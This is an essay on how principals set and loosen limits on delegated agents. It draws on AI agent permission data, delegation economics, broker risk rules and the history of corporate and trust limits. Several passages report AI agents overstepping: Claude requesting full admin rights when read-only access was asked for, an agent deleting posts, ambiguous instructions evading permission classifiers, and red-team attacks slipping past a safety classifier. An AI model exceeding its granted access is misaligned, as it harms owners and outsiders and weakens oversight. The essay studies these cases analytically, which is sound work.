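US law already required such a block under SEC Rule 15c3-5, which was adopted in 2010 and mostly in force by the end of 2011. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires a broker with access to an exchange to have controls designed to reject any order that would exceed a preset limit, both for each customer and for the broker as a whole. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year. A legal duty to have a cap evidently doesn't ensure that the cap works. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight, without admitting or denying the findings, paid $12 million to settle the first case under the rule.

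Knight was supposed to limit itself, so its failure can't show how well a limit works when someone else sets it. But the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) explains that the rule also covers brokers that let customers trade directly through their connection to the market. In that arrangement, the customer is the principal, and the broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of the financial limits. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) says that only the broker may adjust a customer's limit during the day. The broker may use another company's software to enforce the limit, but only if that company is independent of the customer.

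A customer whose trading program is losing money can't raise its spending limit herself, the way Jenkins's account did for his agent. She has to persuade a broker, who could lose money if she can't pay for the trades.

The broker's interests are also a reason not to rely on its limit alone, since it sets the limit to protect itself and the market. The SEC expects it to consider the customer's business, finances and trading patterns, not how much she meant to entrust to a program. Similarly, a bank might give a shop $20,000 of credit when the owner wants her agent to spend at most $1,000. She still needs her own lower cap, and the bank's limit would still apply if she removed it.

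Few companies in an AI agent's supply chain have a broker's reasons to be strict. A company that sells computing credits earns money from every top-up, and artlu's pay-as-you-go provider encourages its users to set higher billing limits. A bank that lends the owner money has more reason to be strict, because it loses money if she can't repay.

Outsiders also loosen limits. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists problems that the regulator's examiners found at brokers, including unreasonable limits and poor procedures for documenting changes to limits and reversing temporary ones. Requests for higher limits seem to be routine, since FINRA's *Market Access* includes a question about how firms train traders to make them.

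Payment software could handle such requests more safely by making every temporary increase expire. If the owner doubles her $1,500 monthly cap for December, it should return to $1,500 automatically on 1 January. The software could also apply a decrease immediately but delay an increase by a day. A shop that needs more stock can usually wait that long, and an agent stuck in a loop would run out of money before the increase took effect.

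## Whether principals loosen limits in practice

A one-day delay won't stop an owner who wants to raise her agent's cap every week. Gwern expects most owners to want that, because limits cost them money. Since the 1970s, economists have modeled how tightly a principal should limit a better-informed agent. In their model, the principal should loosen a limit as the agent's aims come closer to hers, but keep some limit until they match exactly.

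### How high to set the ceiling

The economist Bengt Holmström posed the problem in 1977. A principal has to leave a decision to an agent who knows more than she does but wants something slightly different. She can't use bonuses or fines to influence the agent's choice, so she can only choose which decisions to permit.

Suppose a shop's agent places one stock order a week. The right order is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $1,000, and only the agent sees the sales data that reveal it. The agent always prefers to order $300 more than the right amount. On a scale where $1,000 is 1, let θ be the right order, *y* the actual order and *b* the agent's bias, here 0.3. The owner's loss is (*y* − θ)² and the agent's is (*y* − θ − *b*)², so an order $200 off is four times as bad as one $100 off.

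If the owner sets a ceiling *c*, the agent orders θ + *b* whenever that is below the ceiling, and otherwise orders *c*. The ceiling therefore binds in weeks when θ is between *c* − *b* and 1. The owner can't tell those weeks apart, so her best ceiling is the order she would place if she knew only that she was in one of them. With squared losses, that is the average of θ over those weeks, or the midpoint of the range:

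*c* = ((*c* − *b*) + 1)/2, which gives *c* = 1 − *b*.

Calculus gives the same answer. The owner's expected loss is

*L*(*c*) = *b*²(*c* − *b*) + (*b*³ + (1 − *c*)³)/3,

where the first term covers the weeks in which the agent gets its way and the second covers the weeks in which the ceiling binds. The slope is *b*² − (1 − *c*)². It is zero at *c* = 1 − *b* and positive from there until the ceiling is too high to matter, so any higher ceiling makes her worse off.

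The formula works for a bias of up to 1/2. At 1/2, the ceiling is $500 and the agent orders $500 every week, so the owner might as well place the order herself.

| | Bias of $300 | Bias of $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Best ceiling | $700 | $900 |
| Weeks in which it binds | 60% | 20% |
| Typical error with that ceiling | $232 | $93 |
| Typical error with no ceiling | $300 | $100 |
| Typical error if the owner orders $500 every week | $289 | $289 |

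When the bias falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the best ceiling rises from 0.7 to 0.9. An owner who raises her agent's limit because she has good reason to trust it more is therefore acting optimally under the model. But the best ceiling stays below 1 as long as the agent's goals differ at all from hers.

Melumad and Shibano solved this uniform case in 1991. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, allowed for other distributions and showed that complete delegation is never optimal. They found that a threshold is best for small biases under almost all distributions. Many companies use a threshold, letting division managers approve investments up to a certain size and sending larger ones to their superiors.

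The result that some limit is always worthwhile assumes that maintaining one requires no resources. Compared with complete freedom, the best ceiling reduces the owner's expected loss by 4*b*³/3, so if the bias falls to a third, the benefit falls to a twenty-seventh. An owner who has to spend time answering requests for exceptions could sensibly drop the ceiling well before the bias reaches zero.

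### Menus and budgets

A ceiling isn't always the best kind of limit. Jia (2026) gives a counterexample in *Random Cap* that would also apply to the shop. Suppose the right order is $400 in half the weeks and $900 in the other half, and the agent would always order $100 too much if unrestricted. If the owner permits only orders of exactly $400 or $900, the agent chooses correctly every time, because $400 is closer than $900 to the $500 it would otherwise order in the $400 weeks. The best ceiling, $900, would let it order $500 in those weeks.

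Jia finds that a principal who knows only the average of what the agent will face does best to draw the ceiling at random and announce it before the agent chooses. A larger bias still means lower ceilings that bind more often. Jia admits that such lotteries are uncommon in practice.

The owner may also not know how large the bias is. *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2011) studies a principal who delegates several decisions and wants to do as well as possible against the worst preferences the agent could have. The solution can be a single budget covering all the decisions.

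Suppose the right orders for the next four weeks are $200, $400, $600 and $800, and the owner fixes the total at $2,000. The agent would like to add $300 to each order, but it can add to one only by taking from another. Its best option is therefore to order exactly the right amounts, whether its bias is $300 or $30, provided the bias is the same every week. If the owner fixes the total at $2,400 instead, each order will be $100 too large. A budget can therefore correct a general tendency to overspend, but not a preference for one supplier.

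In *Benefiting from Bias*, Ball and Gao (2023) model an agent that must make an effort to learn the right decision and may not bother. If the agent's bias is small, the best rule sets a ceiling and also forbids a range of decisions around the one the agent would make without that effort. For example, an ordering agent that can't fall back on its usual $500 order has more reason to check the sales figures.

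### Mistaken trust, and changes over time

The owner in the basic model knows the agent's bias, but a real owner has to guess it from the agent's record. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) treats the agent's values and competence as uncertain, and points out that people often delegate to someone whose priorities differ from theirs because that person is more competent. Patients, for example, rely on doctors who spend less time on their case than the patients would like.

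Suppose the owner believes the bias has fallen to $100 and raises the ceiling to $900, but the bias is still $300. Her typical error is $252, compared with $232 under the right ceiling. The difference is small because the model's agent never exceeds the right order by more than $300. Real agents have made much stranger mistakes, such as promising customers goods worth $493,000 for $40. The model is therefore little use for estimating the value of a ceiling against a rare disaster.

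The basic model also covers a single decision, while a standing instruction can cover thousands. In Alonso and Matouschek's repeated version, the principal can overrule the agent every time, so delegated authority is "loaned, not owned", a phrase they borrow from earlier economists. But an owner who has stopped checking won't know when to take the authority back. For example, if a vendor replaces the model behind her agent, the bias could return to 0.3 while the ceiling stays at 0.9.

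### What experienced users of Claude Code do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers some of the best evidence on how real principals change their limits. It covers how people use Claude Code, which at the time asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent.

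The rise fits the prediction that principals loosen limits as they gain experience, but growing trust isn't the only possible explanation. Since manual approval was the default, some users may have got round to changing a setting they never liked. People who reach 750 sessions in a few months are also unusually keen, and may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Even at that level, users kept at least some manual approval in more than half of sessions.

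Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns, versus 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent stops or the user interrupts it.) Anthropic concludes that users move from approving actions beforehand to watching and stepping in when necessary. In the delegation model, this means they replace a ceiling with the power to overrule.

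That power is useful only to someone who is present. Users also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with control. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32 percent, stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 percent, and had enough help to carry on alone in 7 percent. Anthropic had Claude sort these reasons, so the percentages are approximate.

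The longest turns have become longer. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes. By early January 2026, this threshold had risen to more than 45 minutes, though it has since fallen somewhat. The median turn still takes only about 45 seconds. The threshold rose smoothly across Anthropic's model releases, so Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause, and that users were probably also building trust and attempting more ambitious work.

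Some of this loosening looks justified. Among Anthropic staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Supervising less as results improve is roughly what a principal should do under the model.

Anthropic has less detail on the agents that other businesses build with its models. It looked at nearly a million tool calls, which are single actions such as running a program or sending a message. About 80 percent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 percent appeared to have a human involved in some way. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none.

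People were less involved in harder work. They had some part in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 percent of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. If businesses follow the same pattern with standing instructions, an agent running a whole shop will get less supervision than one writing a supplier report.

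### Approval by habit

A user can also loosen a limit without changing any setting, by approving every request. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of the commands they approve are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. When Claude presents a plan, though, users reject it 39 percent of the time.

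Anthropic also tested how well people notice dangerous commands in permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of these commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

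The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic was also comparing them with a product it sells. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline during a session, since the stakes were the same throughout.

We can use these catch rates in the earlier calculation of when a review is worth $1 of a person's time. If an agent is wrong 2 percent of the time and the reviewer catches 13.6 percent of its errors, a review pays for itself only when the possible loss exceeds about $370. If the reviewer catches 17 percent, the threshold is about $290, and at 5 percent it is $1,000. A shopkeeper reading stock orders might catch more or fewer errors than a programmer reading commands. An owner who asks to see fewer decisions may catch more of the errors that matter.

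Repeated approval can also give the wrong impression of what a principal wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that such approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. A product that learned from a user's approvals might offer her agent more authority because she was tired. In the delegation model, this would raise the ceiling even though the bias had not fallen.

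Users who tire of approval prompts also turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking. Some users had accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts a session. In 31 cases, the prompt didn't give enough information for a sensible decision. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains. Since the sample consists of problem reports, it can't show how often auto-approval causes trouble.

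Choosing "always allow" has a more lasting effect than carelessly approving one action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how this choice reduces fatigue but silently expands what the agent may do. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands without a prompt, and that the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules let the agent run any program written in Python or a similar language, which lets it do almost anything. A user who writes such a rule to avoid one annoying prompt may never review it.

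### When the vendor changes the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making *auto mode* the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans. In this mode, a separate program called a classifier checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

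It is hard to say whether auto mode loosens or tightens control. For a user who read every prompt carefully, it removes a check. But 25 percent of interactive sessions had been starting with all permission checks bypassed, and for those users the classifier adds a limit. In the test with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that people had mostly approved. Auto mode also suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, although they apply again if the user leaves auto mode.

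Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Separately, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses. The classifier missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. An instruction such as "Run the shop at a profit" is ambiguous, and *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites another test in which automated permission systems missed some cases of agents exceeding their authority when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous.

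The change also shifts decisions from the principal to the vendor. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of commercial agents, finds that the main alternative to constant prompts is often a reviewing model that users have little or no control over. Anthropic lets customers add their own prohibitions, but a vendor has commercial reasons to want fewer interruptions. Anthropic advertises that customers on its Team and Enterprise plans who use auto mode complete about 25 percent more pieces of code for review.

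### Founders with agents that never stop

Some principals loosen nearly every limit at once. The Star's *Sorry, Mom. You’re chatting with an AI agent, not your son* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes Will Laverty, an 18-year-old software engineer in San Francisco. He has four or five agents, though he has lost count, and leaves his laptop open so they can run around the clock. They can use his social media accounts and his banking information. He said he would rather not know how much he was spending on them, so he didn't check.

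One of his agents began deleting his social media posts at random. Under the delegation model, he should then have tightened its limits, but he said he "wouldn't be able to go back" to life without agents. He also asked how he could otherwise match the success of the people around him. The model leaves out this kind of competition, since its principal compares only her own gains and losses. If everyone around her loosens limits, she may lose customers or investors by keeping hers, even though her agent is no more trustworthy than before.

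Other founders gave their agents a lot of work but watched them closely. Sky Yang, who runs a start-up, left a Chinese New Year party early to check whether an agent was working properly. Another founder, Quinn Leng, messages his agents for several hours a day, even at the gym. These cases show that an owner can give an agent wide authority while spending more of her own time on it, but they can't show how common such habits are, because a reporter chose them for an article about an obsession.

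Axios' *Running your AI-first business* (2026) tells new business owners to let agents carry out much of the work and to supervise outcomes. An owner who follows this advice will notice a fall in sales but may not notice how her agent treats suppliers.

### Limits that principals keep

Mutual funds provide evidence from a much older form of delegation. In *Why constrain your mutual fund manager?* (2004), Almazan, Brown and colleagues examined the restrictions that US share funds placed on their managers between 1994 and 2000. They found systematic patterns consistent with funds choosing restrictions to suit their circumstances. Such patterns would be less likely if the restrictions were merely left over from a more cautious time.

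Written restrictions were more common at funds whose boards had a higher proportion of inside directors, who have ties to the company that runs the fund. These directors may be less willing to police a colleague, and written restrictions could partly make up for that. Experienced Claude Code users did the opposite, giving up approvals but interrupting more often. In both cases, principals seem to treat limits and supervision as partial substitutes. If so, an owner who wants to leave an agent running while she sleeps would need stricter limits than one who watches it work.

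Funds kept restrictions even though they can be expensive. Institutional Investor's *The cost of constraint* describes a study which concluded that common restrictions could take several percentage points off a fund's returns. The magazine concluded that restrictions were worth re-examining, which is the pressure Gwern predicts. But a fund manager has many outside investors who may want assurance that their money won't be exposed to unusual risks, while a shop owner usually has no investors to reassure.

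People often still set the direction when they hand over important work. Stanford researchers studied roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. Anthropic hosted the project but did not control its findings. Over half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, which affect others or are hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters of the conversations, the person set the direction and Claude assisted, and people usually adapted its output before using it. But these were mostly requests, where the user sees the result before anything happens, so they can't show whether the same people would review the work of an agent that ran without them.

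Outside requirements keep people involved in some businesses. Fortune (2026) reports that companies with complicated regulation, physical supply chains or large corporate customers are harder for a solo founder to run with AI, because they need human oversight at too many points. A consumer software company needs oversight at fewer points, and much of the evidence of loosening comes from software.

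Larger organizations have also been slower to accept looser defaults. In August, Anthropic left auto mode optional for Enterprise customers so that administrators had time to review the change, and administrators can turn it off for everyone. But Garner Health made it the default for all 550 employees. The software company Gusto adopted it because engineers, tired of prompts, were starting to bypass permission checks entirely. The company thereby added a limit that many of those engineers would probably not have chosen, and the classifier has since blocked at least one action in about 10 percent of Gusto's sessions.

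AI developers have tightened limits on their own systems too. The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode now refuses certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, even if the user asks for them. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic's staff use auto mode by default. When one employee asked for read-only access to billing records, Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control, and the classifier blocked the attempt. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

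OpenAI went further when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a product it had planned to sell, because of its own tests. This shows that a principal may tighten a limit even at considerable cost. But OpenAI had test results that most owners will never see, and it could expect serious damage to its reputation and business if the model misbehaved.

### Whose losses the limits prevent

Principals have mostly kept or tightened limits where they could see a risk to themselves. Programmers want to protect their files, and fund companies want to keep their investors. Anthropic's scale for rating harm in Claude Code sessions reflects similar concerns. Deleting rows from a company's live database rates a 7 out of 10, and leaking its entire source code rates a 10. Both mainly hurt the user's own organization. The classifier also checks for actions aimed outside the user's systems, which could protect other people,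 but its makers tested it mostly on harm to the user.

The delegation model can include outsiders. Suppose a shop's agent decides how many marketing emails to send each day, up to 1,000, and that the number best for everyone, including the recipients, is always lower by *h* than the number best for the owner. A ceiling that takes everyone into account then satisfies

*c* = ((*c* − *b*) + 1)/2 − *h*, which gives *c* = 1 − *b* − 2*h*.

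If *b* and *h* are both 0.1, the owner sets a ceiling of 900 emails, while the best ceiling for everyone, including the recipients, is 700. If the agent becomes perfectly loyal, *b* falls to zero and the owner has no reason to keep a ceiling, but the best ceiling for everyone rises only to 800. Greater trust between an owner and her agent therefore doesn't remove the need for a limit if other people bear part of the loss.

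Only 0.8 percent of the tool calls in Anthropic's data appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where a user can usually restore an earlier version of a file. A shop's agent writes every day to customers and suppliers, who can't get back the time they spend dealing with a mistaken order or, as in Bottleneck's test, a bill for something they never bought.

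An owner may still care about strangers because they can complain, sue her or stop buying from her. Her limits also sometimes protect them unintentionally. If each email costs the agent one cent, a spending cap of $5 a day limits it to 500 emails a day. If she switches to an email service with a flat monthly fee, her costs become more predictable, but the cap no longer protects the people on the mailing list.

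## What became of legal limits on companies and trusts

Lawmakers have often limited a business to protect people other than its owner. For much of the nineteenth century, a company in England or the United States could act only for the purposes in its founding document. Many US states also capped a company's capital and let it exist for only 20, 30 or 50 years. These limits on purpose, capital and lifespan are close to the three that an instruction like "run the shop at a profit" leaves out. Most of them have since disappeared from company law, and the reasons offer some evidence of how limits on AI agents might fare.

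### The carriage maker's Belgian railway

Under England's Companies Act 1862, a company's founders had to register a *memorandum of association*. One clause stated the company's objects, meaning the kinds of business it existed to do, so that investors would know what their money was for. An act outside those objects was *ultra vires*, Latin for "beyond the powers".

The Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company existed mainly to make and sell railway carriages and equipment. Its directors nevertheless agreed to finance a railway that a contractor named Riche was to build in Belgium. The company later backed out, and Riche sued. In 1875 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the contract had been void from the start and that even the shareholders' approval could not have made it binding.

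This is stricter than the law of agency, under which a shop owner can ratify her manager's oversized coffee order. Ashbury's shareholders could not ratify the deal. Unlike most limits on AI agents, the limit in the memorandum therefore held even if the principals later changed their minds.

Read literally, the rule would have stopped a carriage maker from renting an office unless its memorandum mentioned offices. In an 1880 case about the Great Eastern Railway, the House of Lords accepted that a company could also do whatever was fairly incidental to its stated purpose. A judge can work out afterwards that a coffee seller needs a van, but the proxy in Racioppi's design blocks anything the mandate doesn't mention. The owner therefore has to think of the van in advance or sign a wider mandate when the need arises.

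### Thirty objects, and then any business

Lawyers responded to the Ashbury decision by writing longer memoranda. In *Cotman v Brougham*, which the House of Lords decided on 6 May 1918, a rubber company's memorandum listed its objects under 30 separate heads. CaseMine's summary, *Cotman v. Brougham*, reports that they included promoting other companies and buying any shares that looked profitable. Under a final clause, no object on the list limited any other. Without that clause, a court might have read the list as one main business and 29 things the company could do to support it.

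The rubber company had agreed to help underwrite a new company's share issue, which meant taking shares that other investors didn't buy. It received 17,200 of them and passed them on. After both companies failed, the new company's liquidator (the person winding it up) demanded the capital still owed on the shares. The rubber company's liquidator replied that the company had never had the power to underwrite them.

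The Lords held that the thirty heads covered the deal. Two of the judges criticized such lists because readers could no longer tell from them what business a company was really in. They suggested that Parliament might change the law. But the registrar had accepted the memorandum, and his certificate was conclusive by statute, so the judges had to treat the memorandum as valid.

A later drafting device made even the list unnecessary. The Court of Appeal's *Bell Houses Ltd v City Wall Properties Ltd* (1966) concerned a company that developed housing estates. Its chairman learned from an agent of another company, City Wall, that City Wall needed £1 million of short-term finance. He arranged an introduction to lenders he knew, and his company claimed a £20,000 commission. On the Friday before the trial, City Wall's lawyers argued for the first time that a housing developer had no power to sell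 such a service, so any contract to pay for it was void. The trial judge agreed and dismissed the claim.

The Court of Appeal reversed his decision. The developer's memorandum also let it carry on any other business that its directors thought would be advantageous alongside its existing ones, and their honest opinion was enough. The limit on the directors now depended largely on what they themselves believed. An AI agent would have a similar mandate if its owner let it buy anything it thought would help the shop.

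In all three cases, the party that invoked the limit wanted to avoid paying. Ashbury wanted to get out of its contract, the rubber company's liquidator wanted to resist a demand for capital, and City Wall wanted to avoid a commission. None of the cases involved a shareholder trying to keep the directors to the business he had invested in.

### What Parliament kept

The doctrine also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. Anyone could inspect a company's registered memorandum, so the courts treated everyone who dealt with the company as having read it. In a case reported in 1953, a company formed to make clothes had switched to making veneered panels. A supplier sold it coke for its factory after receiving a letter whose heading described the company as a maker of panels. When the company failed, the supplier could not claim the debt, because the memorandum didn't allow the company to make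 panels. A government committee had concluded in 1945 that the doctrine gave shareholders little real protection and was a trap for outsiders.

Parliament began to protect outsiders in 1972, and the Companies Act 2006 completed the change. Under section 31, a company's objects are unrestricted unless its articles restrict them. Under section 39, no one can challenge the validity of a company's act on the ground that its constitution gave it no capacity to act. Under section 40, when a person deals with the company in good faith, the directors' power to bind it is treated as free of any limit in the constitution.

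The limits still apply inside the company. Section 171 requires directors to follow the company's constitution. Suppose a shop's articles forbid borrowing, and a director borrows £20,000 from a bank that acts in good faith. The company must repay the bank, but it can sue the director for breaking the rule. A shareholder can also ask a court to stop the loan, but only before the company is legally bound to take it.

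This is roughly how agency law treats a manager with apparent authority. That approach would work less well for an AI agent, which has no savings or reputation to lose.

### Ceilings on capital in the United States

US states went further than England and also limited companies' size. Justice Louis Brandeis of the US Supreme Court traced these limits in his dissent in *Liggett v. Lee* (Brandeis, 1933), a case about a Florida tax on chain stores. He wrote that legislatures had at first granted business charters sparingly because they feared monopoly, the subjection of labour to capital, and what might happen if companies that never died kept absorbing property.

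General incorporation laws later let founders form a company without asking the legislature for a special charter, but these laws contained strict limits. A company could usually pursue only certain kinds of business, and its debts were subject to a ceiling. Most states capped its capital too, and the caps rose over time, as the figures Brandeis gives for four states show:

| State | Early ceiling | Later ceilings | Ceiling removed |
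|---|---|---|---|
| New York | $50,000 or $100,000 in some businesses | $2 million until 1881, then $5 million | 1890 |
| Massachusetts | From $5,000 to $200,000, depending on the business | $500,000 for manufacturers until 1871, then $1 million | 1899 (1903 for some businesses) |
| Pennsylvania | $500,000 | $1 million, or $5 million for iron and steel | 1905 |
| Michigan | $100,000 | $10 million or $25 million by 1903, $50 million from 1917 | 1921 |

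Michigan's legislature raised its ceiling on company capital 500-fold before abolishing it. An owner who keeps raising her agent's approval threshold may follow the same path in a few months. Each increase may have been reasonable, since a steel mill needs more capital than a workshop, and prices and markets changed over those decades. But because the legislature raised the ceiling whenever companies outgrew it, the ceiling did little to limit their size.

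The states had also kept companies from growing by controlling other companies. A company normally had no power to own shares in another, which ruled out holding companies. New Jersey began to allow such ownership in 1888 and removed the remaining conditions in 1893. A holding company that controlled ten companies with $1 million of capital each could direct $10 million, even though each company was within a $1 million ceiling. An orchestrator can likewise exceed a limit that each of its subservices stays within.

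### New Jersey's charters

According to Brandeis, the large industrial states removed their limits because companies could avoid them by incorporating elsewhere, not because the states had decided the limits were bad. New Jersey let companies incorporate there and do all their business in other states. Smaller states earned revenue from selling charters, in what Brandeis called a race "not of diligence but of laxity." New York lost both charter revenue and control over the companies that left.

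New York responded quickly, abolishing its ceiling on capital in 1890 and allowing some companies to own shares in others. Two years later its governor approved a special charter for General Electric, modelled on New Jersey's law, because the company would otherwise have gone there. New York loosened its general law again that year and revised it in 1901. Meanwhile, in the first seven months of 1899, New Jersey chartered 1,336 companies with a combined authorized capital of more than $2 billion.

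Firms that arranged charters advertised the absence of limits. A footnote to the dissent from Justice Roberts's majority opinion quotes a 1903 pamphlet that lists the absence of restrictions on capital and debt among the advantages of Maine's laws.

Brandeis wrote this to defend a tax on large companies, so he had reason to stress the harm that competition between states had done. His own dates also suggest that competition only partly explains why states loosened their limits. Permission to incorporate for "any lawful purpose" became common around 1875, and New York raised its ceiling in 1881, both before New Jersey allowed holding companies. Some states were evidently loosening limits because local businesses wanted to grow. Competition then made it very hard for any one state to stop.

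As a result, Brandeis wrote, about 200 non-banking companies directly controlled roughly a quarter of the nation's wealth by 1933. He called the large corporation a "Frankenstein monster" that the states had created. Railways, mass production and national advertising would have favoured large companies under almost any law, so it is hard to say how much smaller they would have stayed under the old ceilings.

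### Trusts that can last forever

A trust resembles a standing instruction more closely than a company does. Its creator, the *settlor*, gives property to a trustee, who manages it for other people according to written terms. Those terms still apply after the settlor dies, when she can no longer correct them. A scheduled program can also outlive its owner, but English law limited how long a trust could last.

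The *rule against perpetuities* says that an interest in property is valid only if it is certain to vest, or fail, within 21 years of the death of somebody alive when the interest was created. An interest vests when it is settled who is entitled to it. Suppose a shop owner leaves her business in trust for her descendants, and her youngest grandchild is two. If that child outlives all the other family members alive at the time and dies at 90, the period ends 21 years later, or 109 years after the trust began. By then it is settled who all the beneficiaries are, and they can end the trust.

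Lawyers give two reasons for the rule. It kept property from becoming impossible to sell, and it limited how much the dead could control the living. A settlor might sensibly provide for relatives she knows, but she can't foresee what her great-great-grandchildren will need. The same concern applies to an owner who writes an instruction for one AI model and leaves it in force after the model has been replaced several times.

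The rule was notoriously complicated. It voided some gifts because of events that were merely possible, such as a man later marrying a woman who was not yet born when the trust began. From the 1950s, many states let courts wait to see what actually happened, and a 1986 model law offered a simple 90-year period. Lawyers had also learned to add a clause that kept a trust within the permitted period even if they had overlooked a problem. For most families, complying this way was cheaper than moving the trust to another state.

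In 1986 Congress changed that calculation by taxing transfers that skip a generation. Each donor could exempt $1 million at first, and later $1.5 million. Money placed in trust under the exemption stayed free of federal transfer taxes for as long as state law let the trust last. Ignoring any growth, a 47 percent tax at each of three deaths would reduce a $1.5 million fund to about $223,000. A trust that never ended could avoid all three taxes. By the end of 2004, twenty states had abolished the rule for trusts.

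Sitkoff and Schanzenbach (2005), in *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds*, measured what abolition did to a state's trust business. They used annual reports that banks and other institutional trustees had filed with federal banking authorities. With a method called difference-in-differences, they compared the change in states that abolished the rule with the change over the same period in states that kept it:

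effect = (change in abolishing states) − (change in other states).

As a hypothetical example, if trust assets rose by $15 billion in a state that abolished the rule and by $9 billion in comparable states that kept it, the estimated effect would be $6 billion. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach also adjusted for other changes in state law and for economic conditions.

They found that abolition raised a state's reported trust assets by about $6 billion on average, or 20 percent, and the average account by about $200,000. Seventeen states abolished the rule during the study period, which ended in 2003. This implies that around $100 billion moved, about a tenth of all reported trust assets. That total has a margin of error, and the reports omit trusts whose trustee is a relative or friend. The method also assumes that, without abolition, trust assets in those states would have changed as they did in the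 other states. If a state abolished the rule just as its banks were expanding for some other reason, the estimate would be too high.

Among states that abolished the rule, Sitkoff and Schanzenbach detected an increase in trust business only in those that did not tax the income of trusts from elsewhere. This makes the estimate more convincing, because it is what one would expect if tax-conscious donors were choosing where to put their money.

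It also means the states gained no direct tax revenue from the trusts they attracted, unlike the states that sold company charters. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach suggest that local lawyers and bankers pressed for abolition because they would earn the fees. Wells Fargo advertised South Dakota as a "place where there is no rule against perpetuities", much as the 1903 pamphlet had advertised Maine. According to Kraning's *Trust the Process*, South Dakota has since become the leading centre for trust assets and attracts billionaires and foreign elites.

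Most settlors seem to have wanted perpetual trusts only for the tax saving, and to have accepted a limit of about a century until keeping it became expensive. Three states had already abolished the rule against perpetuities before 1986, and *Perpetuities, Taxes, and Asset Protection* (Sitkoff and Schanzenbach, 2008) found no evidence that this had brought them more trust business. This counts against the idea that principals will loosen any limit they can. It also shows how fast they may act once a change elsewhere, here in federal tax law, makes a limit very expensive.

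State legislatures abolished the rule with little or no debate about whether it was still useful. New York's governor likewise approved General Electric's charter to keep the company in the state, without having to decide whether limiting capital was a good idea.

### Councils and charities

A public authority's acts can still be void if they exceed its powers. In 1991 the House of Lords held that English local councils had no power to enter interest-rate swaps, contracts whose value depends on how interest rates move. The London borough of Hammersmith and Fulham had made hundreds of them. The banks could not enforce the contracts, and years of litigation followed over money already paid. The doctrine protected local taxpayers from their council's losses, at the expense of banks that had thought the contracts were valid.

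A milder version of the old limits still applies to charities. Section 42 of the Companies Act 2006 narrows the usual protection for outsiders who deal with a charitable company. It still protects someone who didn't know the company was a charity, and someone who paid a full price without knowing that the deal was outside the charity's constitution or its directors' powers. A person who knowingly accepts a gift that the constitution forbids may have to give it back.

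Legal limits on councils have lasted, probably in part because a council can't escape them by reincorporating elsewhere, as companies could in New Jersey. The people who run a council can't change its powers either, because Parliament sets them. A charity's trustees have somewhat more freedom, but the charity usually gets tax relief for keeping to charitable purposes, so the tax authorities have a reason to watch it. In both cases, someone other than the managers controls the limit and benefits when the managers keep to it.

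### Refusing an act before it happens

Courts enforced ultra vires after the fact. By the time judges ruled, Riche had already relied on Ashbury's void contract, and the panel maker had used up its supplier's coke. A proxy that checks an agent's credential can block a coffee order before the wholesaler ships anything. One of the strongest objections to the old doctrine, that innocent suppliers bore the loss, therefore hardly applies to a limit enforced in advance, except where an agent can make promises by some route the proxy doesn't check.

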